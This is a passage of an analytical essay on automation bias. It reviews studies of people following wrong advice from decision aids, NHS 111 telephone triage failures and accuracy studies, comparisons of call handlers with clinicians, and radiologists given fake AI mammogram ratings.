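A critic could accept all these results and still object to the word "bias". Checking takes time, and most checks of a good aid find nothing wrong. Suppose that an aid is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, an undetected error costs 100 minutes, and a check costs 3 minutes. The expected saving from each check is

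0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 minutes

Checking is therefore worthwhile, but the net saving is only one minute per case. If the aid is wrong 3% of the time instead, the expected saving falls to 2.4 minutes, which is 0.6 minutes less than the check takes. The break-even point is an error rate of 3.75%. Below that rate, the best policy is never to check. A person who adopts this policy will follow every wrong answer the aid gives, so a commission error rate of 100% can result from a sensible decision.

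The result also depends on who is harmed by an error. If checking takes the reviewer three minutes but a missed error harms a patient or passenger, the reviewer may be better off not checking, even though people as a whole would be worse off. The students in the flight simulator had very little at stake, since they took part for course credit.

The objection shows that error rates alone do not prove poor judgement, but several of the findings are hard to explain as a calculation of this kind. For example, the students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of the events, and about 94% of its prompts were correct, but they put both figures at around 82%. In the example above, someone who thought the aid was wrong 18% of the time would expect each check to save 14.4 minutes and should check every time.

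The students with the aid also seem to have gained little by watching the gauges less. They did not keep the target significantly better aligned than the control group did, and they found the task just as difficult. If they had followed the aid's correct prompts and also watched the gauges as closely as the control group did, they could have scored about 95 instead of 88.7. This is an upper estimate, since doing both might have taken more effort than either group made, but it suggests that they could have checked the gauges more.

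The pilots' answers are the best evidence against the objection, because they point much more to a lapse of attention than to a deliberate policy. A pilot who had decided that the other fire indicators were not worth checking would presumably say so. Instead, the pilots endorsed a rule they had just broken, and pilots in these studies remembered evidence that had not existed.

### How general the effect is

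The early experiments used cockpit tasks that required people to do several things at once. Later research on AI has produced mixed results. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because one study appears twice in their list of nine, and their subgroups of the nine add up to ten.

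Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited people through Amazon's crowdworking site for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts do something close to their real jobs and found much weaker evidence of the effect. All four studies that did not find the effect also used experts and realistic tasks.

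Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so checking reduces their earnings, while errors don't. If that is the main cause, laboratory studies will exaggerate how often professionals follow wrong advice. But a count of studies ignores the size of each study and of the effect it found. Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, and a small study of them can easily miss a real effect.

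Professional expertise does not remove the effect either. The pilots who shut down the engine were doing a realistic version of their own job, and radiologists have followed wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. They also cite earlier medical studies in which 6% to 11% of consultations with such software changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. These figures are not directly comparable with the students' 65%, which covers only cases where the prompt was wrong.

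In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and time pressure increased reliance. Under time pressure, wrong advice overturned correct estimates no more often, but when it did, the final estimates were further from the truth.

According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely on AI more when a task involves more variables and when the evidence is uncertain or conflicting. If a case is clearly mild or clearly severe, they may not look at the AI's prediction. Very few of the studies in the survey report how complex or clear-cut their cases were, so some of the disagreement between their results may come from differences in the cases rather than in the people.

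## NHS 111: what the questions leave out

NHS 111 is England's free telephone line for urgent health problems. Its call handlers have only the caller's voice and a series of questions on a screen, whereas the pilots in the flight simulators had other instruments to check. If the software has no question about an important symptom, the handler may never hear about it, or may hear about it and not know that it matters.

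### How the software sorts callers

The people who answer 111 calls are "health advisors", who complete a training course but are not doctors or nurses. They use NHS Pathways, a decision aid that many ambulance services also use for 999 emergency calls. NHS England (2026), the body that manages the software, puts its use at more than 2.5 million assessments a month by telephone, online and in person. A telephone assessment has four stages:

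1. The opening questions, known as Module 0, look for immediate threats to life, such as loss of consciousness. A positive answer can send an ambulance straight away.
2. In Module 1, the handler asks for the main symptom and chooses the matching pathway, such as vomiting, rash or headache.
3. The questions in that pathway start with the most serious possibilities and move on to less serious ones. The handler records "yes", "no" or "not sure".
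4. The answers lead to one of a fixed set of outcomes, called dispositions. They range from an ambulance, through contact with a GP service within two or six hours, to self-care at home.

The software rules out serious causes one at a time rather than trying to name the illness, and each "no" moves the caller towards a less urgent outcome. The effect of "not sure" depends on the question, and the software's designers set it in advance. Worwood (2019), then deputy clinical director of NHS Pathways, explained in a letter to another coroner that "not sure" sends an ambulance when the question is whether a very ill patient has the kind of rash that suggests meningitis. In 2014, "not sure" had the same effect as "no" when the question was about abdominal pain in a vomiting child.

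A handler can leave the questions at any point through an option called Early Exit, which transfers the call to a clinician. Worwood listed four situations in which they must do so:

- The caller has several symptoms and cannot say which is the main one. If one of them could affect the airway, breathing or circulation, the handler treats that as the main symptom and continues.
- The handler cannot get enough information.
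- The caller asks about a medicine or a medical procedure.
- The caller mentions a medical history that might complicate the assessment.

Handlers can also transfer any other call they feel is beyond them. NHS England's current rules add calls with three "not sure" answers to those for transfer. The software's licence requires services to have clinicians available day and night.

Handlers can also type notes for the next professional who deals with the patient, but these never change the outcome. A handler who notices something the questions don't cover can therefore only ask further questions, hoping an answer will fit one of the options, or pass the call to a clinician.

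### William Mead

William Mead was just over a year old when he died in Cornwall on 14 December 2014. He had pneumonia, and a streptococcal infection had led to sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own tissues and organs. His mother had called 111 the previous afternoon. The handler chose the vomiting pathway, and the 14-minute call ended with an instruction that a health professional should speak to the family within six hours. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) examined the call question by question.

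| Question in the software | What his mother reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Is he fighting for every breath? | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured | The handler did not probe enough |
| Is he limp or floppy? | Not floppy, but limp, and his arm flopped down if lifted | The handler did not probe |
| Does he have abdominal pain? | No clear answer | "No", leading to six hours; "yes" would have led to two |
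| Has he been crying for more than an hour? | For 45 minutes, but he was now calmer | "No" |
| Has he had a fever for three days, or has it returned after three days? | A fever for a day and a half | Criterion not met |
| No question about a fall in temperature | His temperature was lower than expected | No effect on the outcome |

Only the last row describes a question missing from Pathways. A drop from a high temperature to a low one can be a warning sign of sepsis, but because Pathways had no question about it, even a perfect description of the change could not have made the triage outcome more urgent.

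There were questions about crying and fever, but William fell short of their thresholds. A "no" after 45 minutes of crying counts the same as a "no" for a child who has not cried at all. His mother also mentioned that he was "just staring into space". Someone who considered everything together might have worried about a limp child with laboured breathing and a vacant stare, even though no single answer was decisive. A series of separate yes-or-no questions cannot easily combine several near misses. The present rule about three "not sure" answers might not help either, because a doubtful answer that the handler records as "no" does not count towards the three.

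NHS England found no serious failing in the handler's decisions, but concluded that the handler should have probed more and recognised the call as complex. That was hard to do, because handlers were trained not to deviate from the questions but also to explore unclear answers. Knowing that the child had sepsis also makes it much easier to see which remarks deserved a follow-up question.

William was crying in the background during the call. When the findings first became public in January 2016, BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* reported that a medic taking the call would probably have recognised the cries of a child in distress. An opposition MP said much the same in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *William Mead* (2016). The version that NHS England published in May says only that a clinician might have noticed. It uses "probably"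 for a different scenario, in which a two-hour outcome led a GP to ring while William was still crying.

William was asleep when the out-of-hours GP rang, nearly three hours after the first call. The GP offered an appointment, but when William's mother asked for his professional opinion, he advised leaving William to sleep. He did not recognise the significance of the fall in temperature, and the investigators thought many GPs would not have known about it. A clinician on the first call might therefore have heard the distress but still missed the same sign that the software missed.

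Doctors had also missed earlier opportunities. William had seen GPs three times in October and November with a persistent cough, and the investigators thought these visits should have prompted more active steps, such as antibiotics, a chest X-ray or a referral. On the day before the 111 call, a GP found he had a temperature of 40°C but did not record it or measure his heart rate. The investigators concluded that this GP should have sent him to hospital, and they criticised both the GP and the out-of-hours doctor for vague advice about when to seek help again. In their view, William would probably have survived if any one of these steps had gone differently. The gap in the software was therefore one of several failures, and avoiding an earlier one could have made the 111 call unnecessary.

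In its response, NHS England (2016) added a question about cold hands and feet in severely ill young children, and widened the guidance on recognising confusion in children aged one to five. It also required that babies under one who were cool, cold or clammy go to an emergency department within an hour. William would have been just over two weeks too old for this rule. The rule also depends on the child's condition at the time of the call, whereas the sign in William's case was a change from hot to cool.

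### The Covid-19 line

In March 2020, England set up a separate Covid-19 service in under a week. Callers reached it by dialling 111 and choosing the coronavirus option. Its nearly 6,000 newly recruited handlers had no access to NHS Pathways and no training in it. Instead, they read out a much shorter online assessment. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health service, describes this assessment in *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*.

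NHS 111 told callers with neither a cough nor a high temperature that they did not need to speak to anyone. It asked callers with symptoms whether they were so ill that they had stopped all of their usual daily activities. Those who said yes could go on to a clinician, and those who said no were advised to stay at home. The service did not ask about other illnesses.

A 60-year-old man with diabetes might have a worsening cough but still get up to make his meals. He has not stopped all his usual activities, so under the assessment he should answer "no" and stay at home. A healthy 25-year-old who has spent the day in bed with a fever might answer "yes" and speak to a clinician. If the 60-year-old mentions his diabetes, the assessment has nowhere to record it. The handler could ask a clinician on the floor for help, but one might not be free at busy times.

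The omission was partly understandable, because the service grew out of plans for an influenza pandemic and doctors at first knew little about which conditions made Covid-19 more dangerous. But evidence about diabetes soon accumulated. From 13 March the ordinary 111 software included a question about diagnosed conditions, including diabetes and heart and lung disease, but the Covid-19 line never did.

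HSSIB looked closely at four men who died after calling 111 that spring, three with diabetes and one with multiple sclerosis. The missing question may not fully explain their deaths, because most of their calls went to the ordinary service, which should have taken these conditions into account, and clinicians spoke to at least three of the men. On the third call about one of them, Ali, the software's outcome was an ambulance, subject to a clinician's approval. The clinician decided on further care at home instead, and Ali died later that day.

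The wording of a question could also mislead a clinician. One clinician asked another of the men, Dr C, whether he ever had to fight for breath. He said his breathing was sometimes laboured but he would not describe it as a fight. The clinician recorded "No difficulties in breathing". William Mead's mother had given almost the same answer to almost the same question five years earlier. Both patients' breathing was somewhere between normal and the extreme that the question described.

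Many people who called 111 in March 2020 were never asked any questions, because only around half of the roughly three million calls were answered. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found that the services could not cope with demand.

### Missed cases among 40,261 callers

Investigations of deaths start from calls that went badly, so they cannot show how often triage fails. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who called Yorkshire's 111 service with suspected Covid-19 between March and June 2020. The study used hospital and death records to find out who died or needed organ support, such as ventilation, within 30 days of the first call. The figures below are rounded to the nearest five.

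| Outcome of the first call | Died or needed organ support | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or urgent assessment | 890 | 15,035 | 15,925 |
| Self-care or non-urgent assessment | 310 | 24,025 | 24,335 |
| Total | 1,200 | 39,060 | 40,260 |

Of the 1,200 people who went on to die or need organ support, 890 had been given an urgent response, a sensitivity of 74.2%. Of the 39,060 who did not, 24,025 had not been given an urgent response, a specificity of 61.5%. About one in 18 of the people given an urgent response went on to die or need organ support, compared with about one in 78 of the others.

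Not all of the 310 were clear mistakes. Only 85 were told to look after themselves, while the rest were due a non-urgent assessment. Some may not have been seriously ill when they called, since a person can deteriorate a great deal in 30 days. When Marincowitz and colleagues counted only deaths and organ support within three days, sensitivity rose to 81.4%. They judged the overall accuracy similar to that of the tools emergency departments use to sort patients, even though a call handler cannot measure a pulse or oxygen level.

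These results come from NHS Pathways, not the separate Covid-19 line, so they cannot show what harm the missing question about other illnesses did. They do suggest that asking about an illness is not enough. Among callers who died or needed organ support, those with diabetes had 1.66 times the odds of receiving a non-urgent outcome, after adjustment for factors such as age. The NHS Pathways questions covered diabetes, but the answer apparently had too little effect on how urgently the call was rated.

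People who called more than once were also more likely to have their case missed. Compared with a single call, the odds were 1.77 times as high for two calls and about four times as high for three or more. Causation could partly run the other way, because someone who gets no urgent help has more reason to call again. But the association remained when the researchers used the last call before the person's deterioration instead of the first. The estimate for three or more calls was then very imprecise. Marincowitz and colleagues proposed treating repeated calls as a warning sign. After William Mead's death, NHS England had already been considering a question about recent contact with health services.

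After the software was changed in June 2020, it caught a larger share of cases but also wrongly flagged a larger share of other callers. Sensitivity rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, while specificity fell from 62.7% to 51.5%. The callers and the state of the epidemic had also changed, so the new version may not explain the whole difference.

### Oliver Shelley

Oliver Shelley was 17 when he died of meningococcal septicaemia, a bacterial infection of the blood, on 22 July 2024. His parents had called 999, but the ambulance service used the same software as NHS 111. In *Oliver Shelley* (2026), Henderson, the coroner, recorded that his parents reported vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that did not fade under pressure, and said they feared meningitis.

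This time the relevant question existed. According to NHS England, questions about such a rash in a patient who cannot carry on normal activities appear in more than 100 pathways. The route to an ambulance was short:

1. Choose a main symptom. "Behaviour change", "rash", "vomiting" and "headache" were all suitable.
2. Can the patient carry out normal everyday activities? Oliver apparently could not.
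3. Does he have a rash that does not fade when pressed? His parents had already said so.
4. Send a Category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent kind.

The handler got stuck at step 1. Any of the four symptoms would have led to the same ambulance response, but the handler had no way of knowing this. Six minutes into the call, they asked for help and asked whether there was a meningitis pathway. There wasn't, because the software sorts people by symptom, not disease. The senior colleague who advised them was not a clinician, and the handler eventually placed the case in a queue for one.

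According to Henderson's report, the call ended at 15:51, an hour after it began, with a promise that someone would ring back within 20 minutes. By about 15:55, Oliver's parents had taken him to hospital themselves. The return call came an hour and 41 minutes after the first call ended. Doctors began treating him soon after he arrived, but he died that night. Henderson did not conclude that an ambulance would have saved him.

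She asked for a dedicated sepsis algorithm. The ambulance service had accepted that the handler did not follow the rules, but its investigation also found that handlers struggled when a patient had several possible signs of sepsis at once. Oliver's parents had described his condition clearly and named the likely illness. A handler who could select "possible sepsis" would not have had to decide whether the rash mattered more than the vomiting.

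NHS England defended the existing design in its reply of July 2026. It argued that the software can screen for sepsis even if the caller does not recognise the signs, because the questions are part of the pathways for vomiting, headache and many other symptoms. William Mead's case supports this argument. His mother called about vomiting, and neither she nor the handler had any reason to choose a sepsis pathway, so only a question within the vomiting pathway could have helped.

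But the two approaches are compatible. The existing questions could stay, and a new option for callers who suspect meningitis or sepsis could lead straight to them. Many worried parents would use it for children with minor illnesses, but the questions about normal activities and the rash would still distinguish most of those cases from one like Oliver's.

NHS England also argued that the handler should not have needed such an option. Under the rules, handlers should pass a caller with several symptoms and no main one to a clinician immediately. Concerns about Oliver's consciousness were a further reason to treat the call as urgent, since an unconscious patient gets at least a Category 2 ambulance. This is a fair criticism of how the handler managed the call, but the rule works only if a clinician is free. NHS England acknowledged that Pathways takes no account of local delays, and in Oliver's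 case referral to a clinician meant joining a queue. The ambulance service has since told staff to involve clinicians earlier and introduced a system that moves higher-risk patients up that queue.

### Absent and unreachable questions

A question is absent if no route through the software leads to it. Examples are questions about the fall in William Mead's temperature and about the other illnesses of people who called the Covid-19 line. A question about the amount taken in a drug overdose may be a recent example. *Coroner raises concerns about ambulance triage of drug overdose* (Bone, 2026) reports a coroner's warning that an emergency triage algorithm should consider how much of a drug a person has taken, as well as which drug.

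A question is unreachable if it exists but the caller's route does not lead to it. Oliver Shelley's case shows how easily a designer could overlook such a question. Someone checking the software for questions about a meningitis rash would have found them in over 100 places and might have concluded that it covered the disease well. They would have found the problem only by testing a call in which the handler could not choose a main symptom.

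Questions missing from the software are like the branches missing from the car fault tree. Experts can look for them by comparing the software with a list of warning signs. Adding a question is the obvious remedy, but each one takes time and may send more healthy people to hospital. Worwood put the number of calls at more than 16.4 million a year. If a new question wrongly raised the urgency of 1% of them, it would create about 164,000 unnecessary urgent cases a year, or about 450 a day.

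Adding more questions to the pathways does not help a caller who cannot reach them. In 2019, after the death of Jennifer Withey, a coroner in Cornwall suggested using the handler's typed notes as another route to those questions. For example, if a handler typed that a patient had a rash that did not fade, the software could raise an alert whichever pathway the call was following.

Worwood rejected the idea, arguing that the notes might contradict the recorded answers and leave the handler with no clear outcome, and that people without medical training could not reliably describe symptoms in their own words. He also thought that software could not yet interpret such notes safely, though he expected this might change. These objections are strongest for vague descriptions such as "looks unwell" and weaker when a caller volunteers a specific sign that the software already asks about.

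## Call handlers compared with clinicians who use triage software

NHS 111 handlers pass many calls to nurses and paramedics, who also use triage software. Comparing the two groups should show whether expertise changes the conclusions people reach with a decision aid. The clinicians usually recommend less urgent care than the handlers do, but it is harder to establish whether they are right to do so.

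### The same calls, assessed twice

About half of all 111 calls go on to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the patient back and reassesses the case. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) followed 98,946 of these calls in north-west England. The handlers had used NHS Pathways, and the clinicians used a different program, Odyssey. The researchers put both sets of outcomes on one scale of urgency, then checked hospital records to see which patients went to an emergency department within 24 hours of the clinician's assessment.

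| Measure | Urgency level | Handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Within 6 hours or sooner | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Specificity | Within 1 hour or sooner | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Positive predictive value | Within 2 hours or sooner | about 21% | 46% |

The handlers caught more of the patients who went to hospital, and the clinicians raised far fewer false alarms. Each row uses a different threshold, but the contrast is just as clear when both groups are compared at the same one. At "within 2 hours", the sensitivity and specificity calculated from the published counts are 78% and 30% for the handlers, and 49% and 87% for the clinicians.

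Some of the patients whom clinicians rated as less urgent were very ill. Emergency department staff judged that 3,003 patients needed very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. Handlers had marked 52.5% of these patients for care within an hour, and clinicians had marked 23.2%. Clinicians had chosen a level less urgent than care within six hours for 493 of the 3,003 (16.4%), and handlers had done so for about 5%. More than a third of the 493 were children under five.

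A group that always recommends faster care will catch more urgent cases even if it is no better at recognising them. One way to separate caution from skill is to compare the groups at thresholds where they caught about the same number of patients. The handlers' "within 1 hour" threshold and the clinicians' "within 2 hours" threshold match closely. The handlers' total in the first row comes from an earlier paper on the same calls, Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*.

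| | Handlers, within 1 hour | Clinicians, within 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calls marked | 36,424 | 19,984 |
| Patients who went to an emergency department | about 8,740 | 9,188 |
| Patients whom staff there judged very urgent | 1,577 | 1,655 |

The clinicians found slightly more of both kinds of patient while marking just over half as many calls. This suggests that they were better at telling urgent cases from the rest, and that their lower sensitivity came from requiring more evidence before choosing an urgent outcome.

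However, the choice of calls puts the handlers at a disadvantage. The study left out the roughly 24% of callers whom NHS 111 refers directly to emergency care and the 15% it advises to look after themselves. These were presumably the clearest cases, so the results probably understate how well handlers sort callers overall. The clinicians also spoke to the patients later, which gave symptoms more time to develop or ease.

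### When the advice changes the outcome

A deeper problem with using hospital attendance as the test is that people often go to hospital because someone has told them to. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, traced 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber. Of the callers whom 111 advised to go to an emergency department, 68.6% went within 48 hours, compared with 8.5% of those it directed to primary or community care, such as a GP or pharmacist.

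Much of that gap must reflect real differences in illness, but advice alone could make triage look accurate. Suppose that 1,000 callers are all equally ill, and a clinician picks 200 of them at random to send to hospital. If callers respond at the rates above, 137 of the 200 will go, and so will 68 of the other 800. Measured against attendance, the clinician's random choices would have a sensitivity of 67%, a specificity of 92% and a positive predictive value of 69%.

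A handler who rated the same callers first would get no such benefit, because the clinician's advice would replace the handler's before most callers acted on it. Even a skilled handler's ratings would therefore look worse than they were. The example exaggerates the effect in north-west England, where the urgent care service would have given many patients with urgent ratings an appointment instead of advising them to go to hospital. The bias still favours the clinicians, but its size is unknown.

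Advice also affects which patients turn up. In the adult data, hospitals admitted 37% of the people who came to an emergency department after 111 had recommended self-care or primary care, but only 16% of those who came on 111's advice. People who expect to manage at home may go to hospital only if they get worse or a GP sends them, so the difference doesn't mean that 111 sent the wrong patients to hospital.

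Admission and the urgency rating on arrival are better outcome measures than attendance because hospital staff decide them after examining the patient. The pattern was similar when Sexton and colleagues used admission. Sensitivity at "within 6 hours" was 94.1% for handlers and 81.5% for clinicians, and positive predictive value at "within 2 hours" was 9.2% for handlers and 18.0% for clinicians. But both measures count only patients who reach hospital, so they leave out anyone who stayed at home after a clinician wrongly reassured them.

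Death records, which Marincowitz and colleagues used in their study of Covid-19 callers, would show deaths at home. But they can mislead in the opposite direction. If an ambulance arrives in time to save a patient's life, the correct decision to send it looks like a false alarm.

### What the software lets each group decide

Call handlers and clinicians differ most on calls about children. In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) analysed 972,221 calls about under-16s from 2014 to 2017. A clinician took part in about a quarter of them, nearly always after a handler had started the call.

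| Advice | Clinician took part | Handler only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care or care by a parent | 31% | 0.9% |
| Primary care | 45% | 73% |
| Emergency department | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Ambulance | 2.4% | 5.3% |

In most of the remaining calls, the caller hung up before receiving a recommendation.

Judgement alone seems unlikely to explain the handlers' 0.9%. Parents ring about many minor illnesses, and an adult with no medical training would probably think that more than one child in a hundred could stay at home. A simpler explanation is that Pathways rarely led handlers to that outcome. Handlers have to accept the outcome their answers produce, while clinicians can depart from it. The 0.9% may therefore reflect the software's thresholds more than the people using it. Lewis and colleagues could not determine which was the main source of the caution.

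The way calls reached the clinicians may also have widened the gap. If the software prompted handlers to transfer calls about children who seemed only mildly ill, the clinicians would have made self-care decisions that handlers had no chance to make.

The clinicians' advice does not appear to have been reckless. Among children whose parents received self-care advice, the odds of going to an emergency department within 48 hours were 36% lower if a clinician had taken part. Among those who went, the odds of admission were similar, at 1.2 times those in the handler-only group (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.8). Only about 2,300 of the 87,000 children in the self-care group went, so a moderate increase in risk is still possible. Admissions by other routes in the following week were less common after a clinician's advice.

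To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of permission to override the software, a study would need people with different training to use the same software under the same rules. Varley, Warren and colleagues (2016) came close to this in *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status on triage call*. They studied 35 nurses in GP practices who had all been taught to use the same program in the same way and were free to disregard its advice. After adjustment for other factors, practice nurses recommended a further consultation for 90% of callers, compared with 66% for nurse practitioners, who have more advanced training and can diagnose and treat patients independently.

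The sample contained only eight nurse practitioners, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra consultations were necessary. Still, neither the software nor its rules can explain the difference. Confidence may explain part of it, because nurses who felt less prepared also recommended more follow-up.

Different software can also lead to different conclusions. O'Cathain, Webber and colleagues (2003), in *NHS Direct*, gave the same 119 written cases to nurses at four call centres of the telephone service that preceded NHS 111. Each centre used a different program. The nurses' agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. According to a later review, Islam, Sabbe and colleagues (2021), *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors*, the share of cases sent to emergency departments ranged from 22%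 to 44%, depending on the program. The programs that caught more of the necessary visits also recommended more unnecessary ones.

Only one nurse used each program, so the range may partly reflect differences between the four nurses. That is a serious possibility, because clinicians using the same software can differ widely. Sexton and colleagues (2023) examined how often each of 259 clinicians chose care within six hours. The middle half of the clinicians chose it in 38% to 70% of their calls. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and main symptom, the odds of choosing it differed 55-fold between the two ends of the range, excluding the most extreme 5% of clinicians. For a type of call where a typical clinician would choose care within six hours 55% of the time, a clinician at the low end would choose it about 14% of the time and one at the high end about 90%.

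Clinicians also differed in how often they may have made mistakes. In the 2025 study, the odds of giving a low urgency rating to a patient who was then admitted to hospital varied about 16-fold across the same range. Calls were not assigned at random, so some clinicians may have had harder cases in ways the records don't capture. But which clinician handled the call predicted an urgent outcome better than anything else the researchers measured, including the patient's main symptom, so an average for clinicians hides large differences between them.

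These clinicians also changed most of the first assessments, lowering the urgency of 74% of calls and raising it for 12%. They lowered the urgency of 92% of the calls that handlers had marked for care within an hour. Like override rates for drug alerts, these figures cannot show whether the nurses judged each call on its merits or had learned to expect false alarms.

### GPs as reviewers and as triagists

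Some services have used GPs instead of nurses. Anderson and Roland's *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred* describes how four GPs were placed in a 111 call centre in Cambridgeshire in late 2014. Whenever Pathways led a handler towards sending a caller to A&E (the hospital emergency department), a GP rang the caller back and made a new decision. The GPs often had the patient's medical record and did not have to follow the software. They upheld 400 of 1,474 referrals (27%), sent 45% of the callers to an out-of-hours clinic or minor injuries unit, and recommended self-care or another alternative for 28%.

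The headline of Pulse's *Three-quarters of NHS 111 referrals to A&E are unnecessary* was stronger than the study could support, as the article itself made clear. Nobody followed the patients to find out whether the GPs were right. The GPs also saw only flagged cases, so like other reviewers in that position, they could correct false alarms but not find missed emergencies. In Sexton and colleagues' study, nurses saw calls at every level of urgency and raised the rating of more than 11,000 of them.

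A Danish study covered both kinds of error and avoided the problem of advice changing the outcome. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, examined 1,294 recorded calls to two out-of-hours services. At one, GPs answered without triage software. At the other, nurses had to use it, and doctors from various specialties could choose to. A panel of 24 doctors listened to the recordings and judged whether each decision was too cautious or not cautious enough. The figures below count only errors large enough to matter clinically.

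| | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with software | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| GPs without software | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Doctors from various specialties | 6.1% | 8.2% |

The nurses under-triaged about half as often as the GPs and over-triaged about twice as often. The nurses' overall error rate was 12.8%, close to the GPs' 11.6%. The other doctors had more training than the nurses but did no better on the two measures combined, perhaps because few of them had a GP's experience of judging common illnesses at an early stage.

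The software may have helped the nurses by prompting them. The panel rated them poor at asking the essential questions in 28% of calls, compared with 36% for the GPs. But the nurses' calls were also longer, averaging 4 minutes 44 seconds compared with just under 3 minutes, and the nurses were paid by the hour while the GPs received a fee for each service. Graversen and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the software.

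The panel's judgements also have weaknesses. Only one doctor assessed each call, and the assessors tended to favour triagists from their own background. None of them was a nurse, and the results generally became more favourable to the nurses when the researchers adjusted for this. The assessors also worked from recordings, so if neither the nurse nor the caller mentioned an important symptom, they could notice that a question was missing but could not know the answer.

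*Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and Britten, 2014) randomly assigned 42 GP practices, with 20,990 patients, to triage by GPs, triage by nurses with software, or usual care. Random assignment can rule out that one group received harder calls. Over the next 28 days, patients averaged 2.65 contacts with health services under GP triage, 2.81 under nurse triage and 1.91 with usual care. Patients triaged by nurses had only 6% more contacts than those triaged by GPs, although both groups had far more than patients given usual care. Costs were similar in all three groups. The trial provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because only eight patients died within a week and the researchers did not link these deaths to the type of triage.

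### What "more accurate" means

Researchers have no agreed standard for a correct triage decision. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) describes a review in which the share of appropriate decisions ranged from 44% to 98%. Some studies compared the advice with an expert's opinion, others with the later diagnosis or treatment, and others with the patient's view.

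Sexton and colleagues call clinicians' triage more accurate. Clinicians had higher specificity and positive predictive value than call handlers, but not higher sensitivity. Whether their triage is better depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. At "within 2 hours", handlers marked 50,444 more calls than clinicians. The table divides those extra calls into true cases and false alarms, using three definitions of a true case.

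| Definition of a true case | Extra true cases | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to an emergency department | 5,428 | 45,016 | 8 |
| Admitted to hospital | 2,911 | 47,533 | 16 |
| Very urgent on arrival | 811 | 49,633 | 61 |

At this threshold, the handlers' ratings are better to act on if missing a very urgent patient does more harm than 61 unnecessary urgent assessments, and the clinicians' ratings are better if it does less. The figure of 61 is somewhat too high because about one in seven emergency patients had no recorded urgency rating. Missed patients were given a lower urgency rating but were not refused care, and all the patients in the table still reached hospital within a day.

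False alarms can harm patients as well as waste money. Each one takes up an appointment or a clinician's time, and a long queue, like the one Oliver Shelley's case joined, delays care for callers who are seriously ill.

When a clinician reassesses a call after a handler, the clinician's rating replaces the handler's, so the service gets the clinician's lower sensitivity as well as fewer false alarms. Requiring a second opinion before a clinician greatly lowers a call's urgency could recover some of the handlers' sensitivity. In the north-west England data, clinicians moved 6,238 calls from "within 1 hour" to self-care or no urgency, so reviewing these would have added about 11 reviews a day across the three providers.

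## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI ratings

Unlike a clinician reassessing a 111 call, who depends on what the caller describes, a radiologist reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can check the AI's rating against the image it analysed. Even so, radiologists in a 2023 experiment did far worse when a supposed AI gave the wrong rating. In a large Swedish trial, however, screening with AI support found more cancers than screening without it.

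### A supposed AI that was sometimes wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, though no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

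| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images with wrong AI suggestions. This group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

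The radiologists read every image with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how they would have done alone. The images with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. It tested 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students on 21 eardrum photographs, first without AI and then with invented AI advice.

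| Photographs | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| 3 with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |
| All 21 | 64% | 75% |

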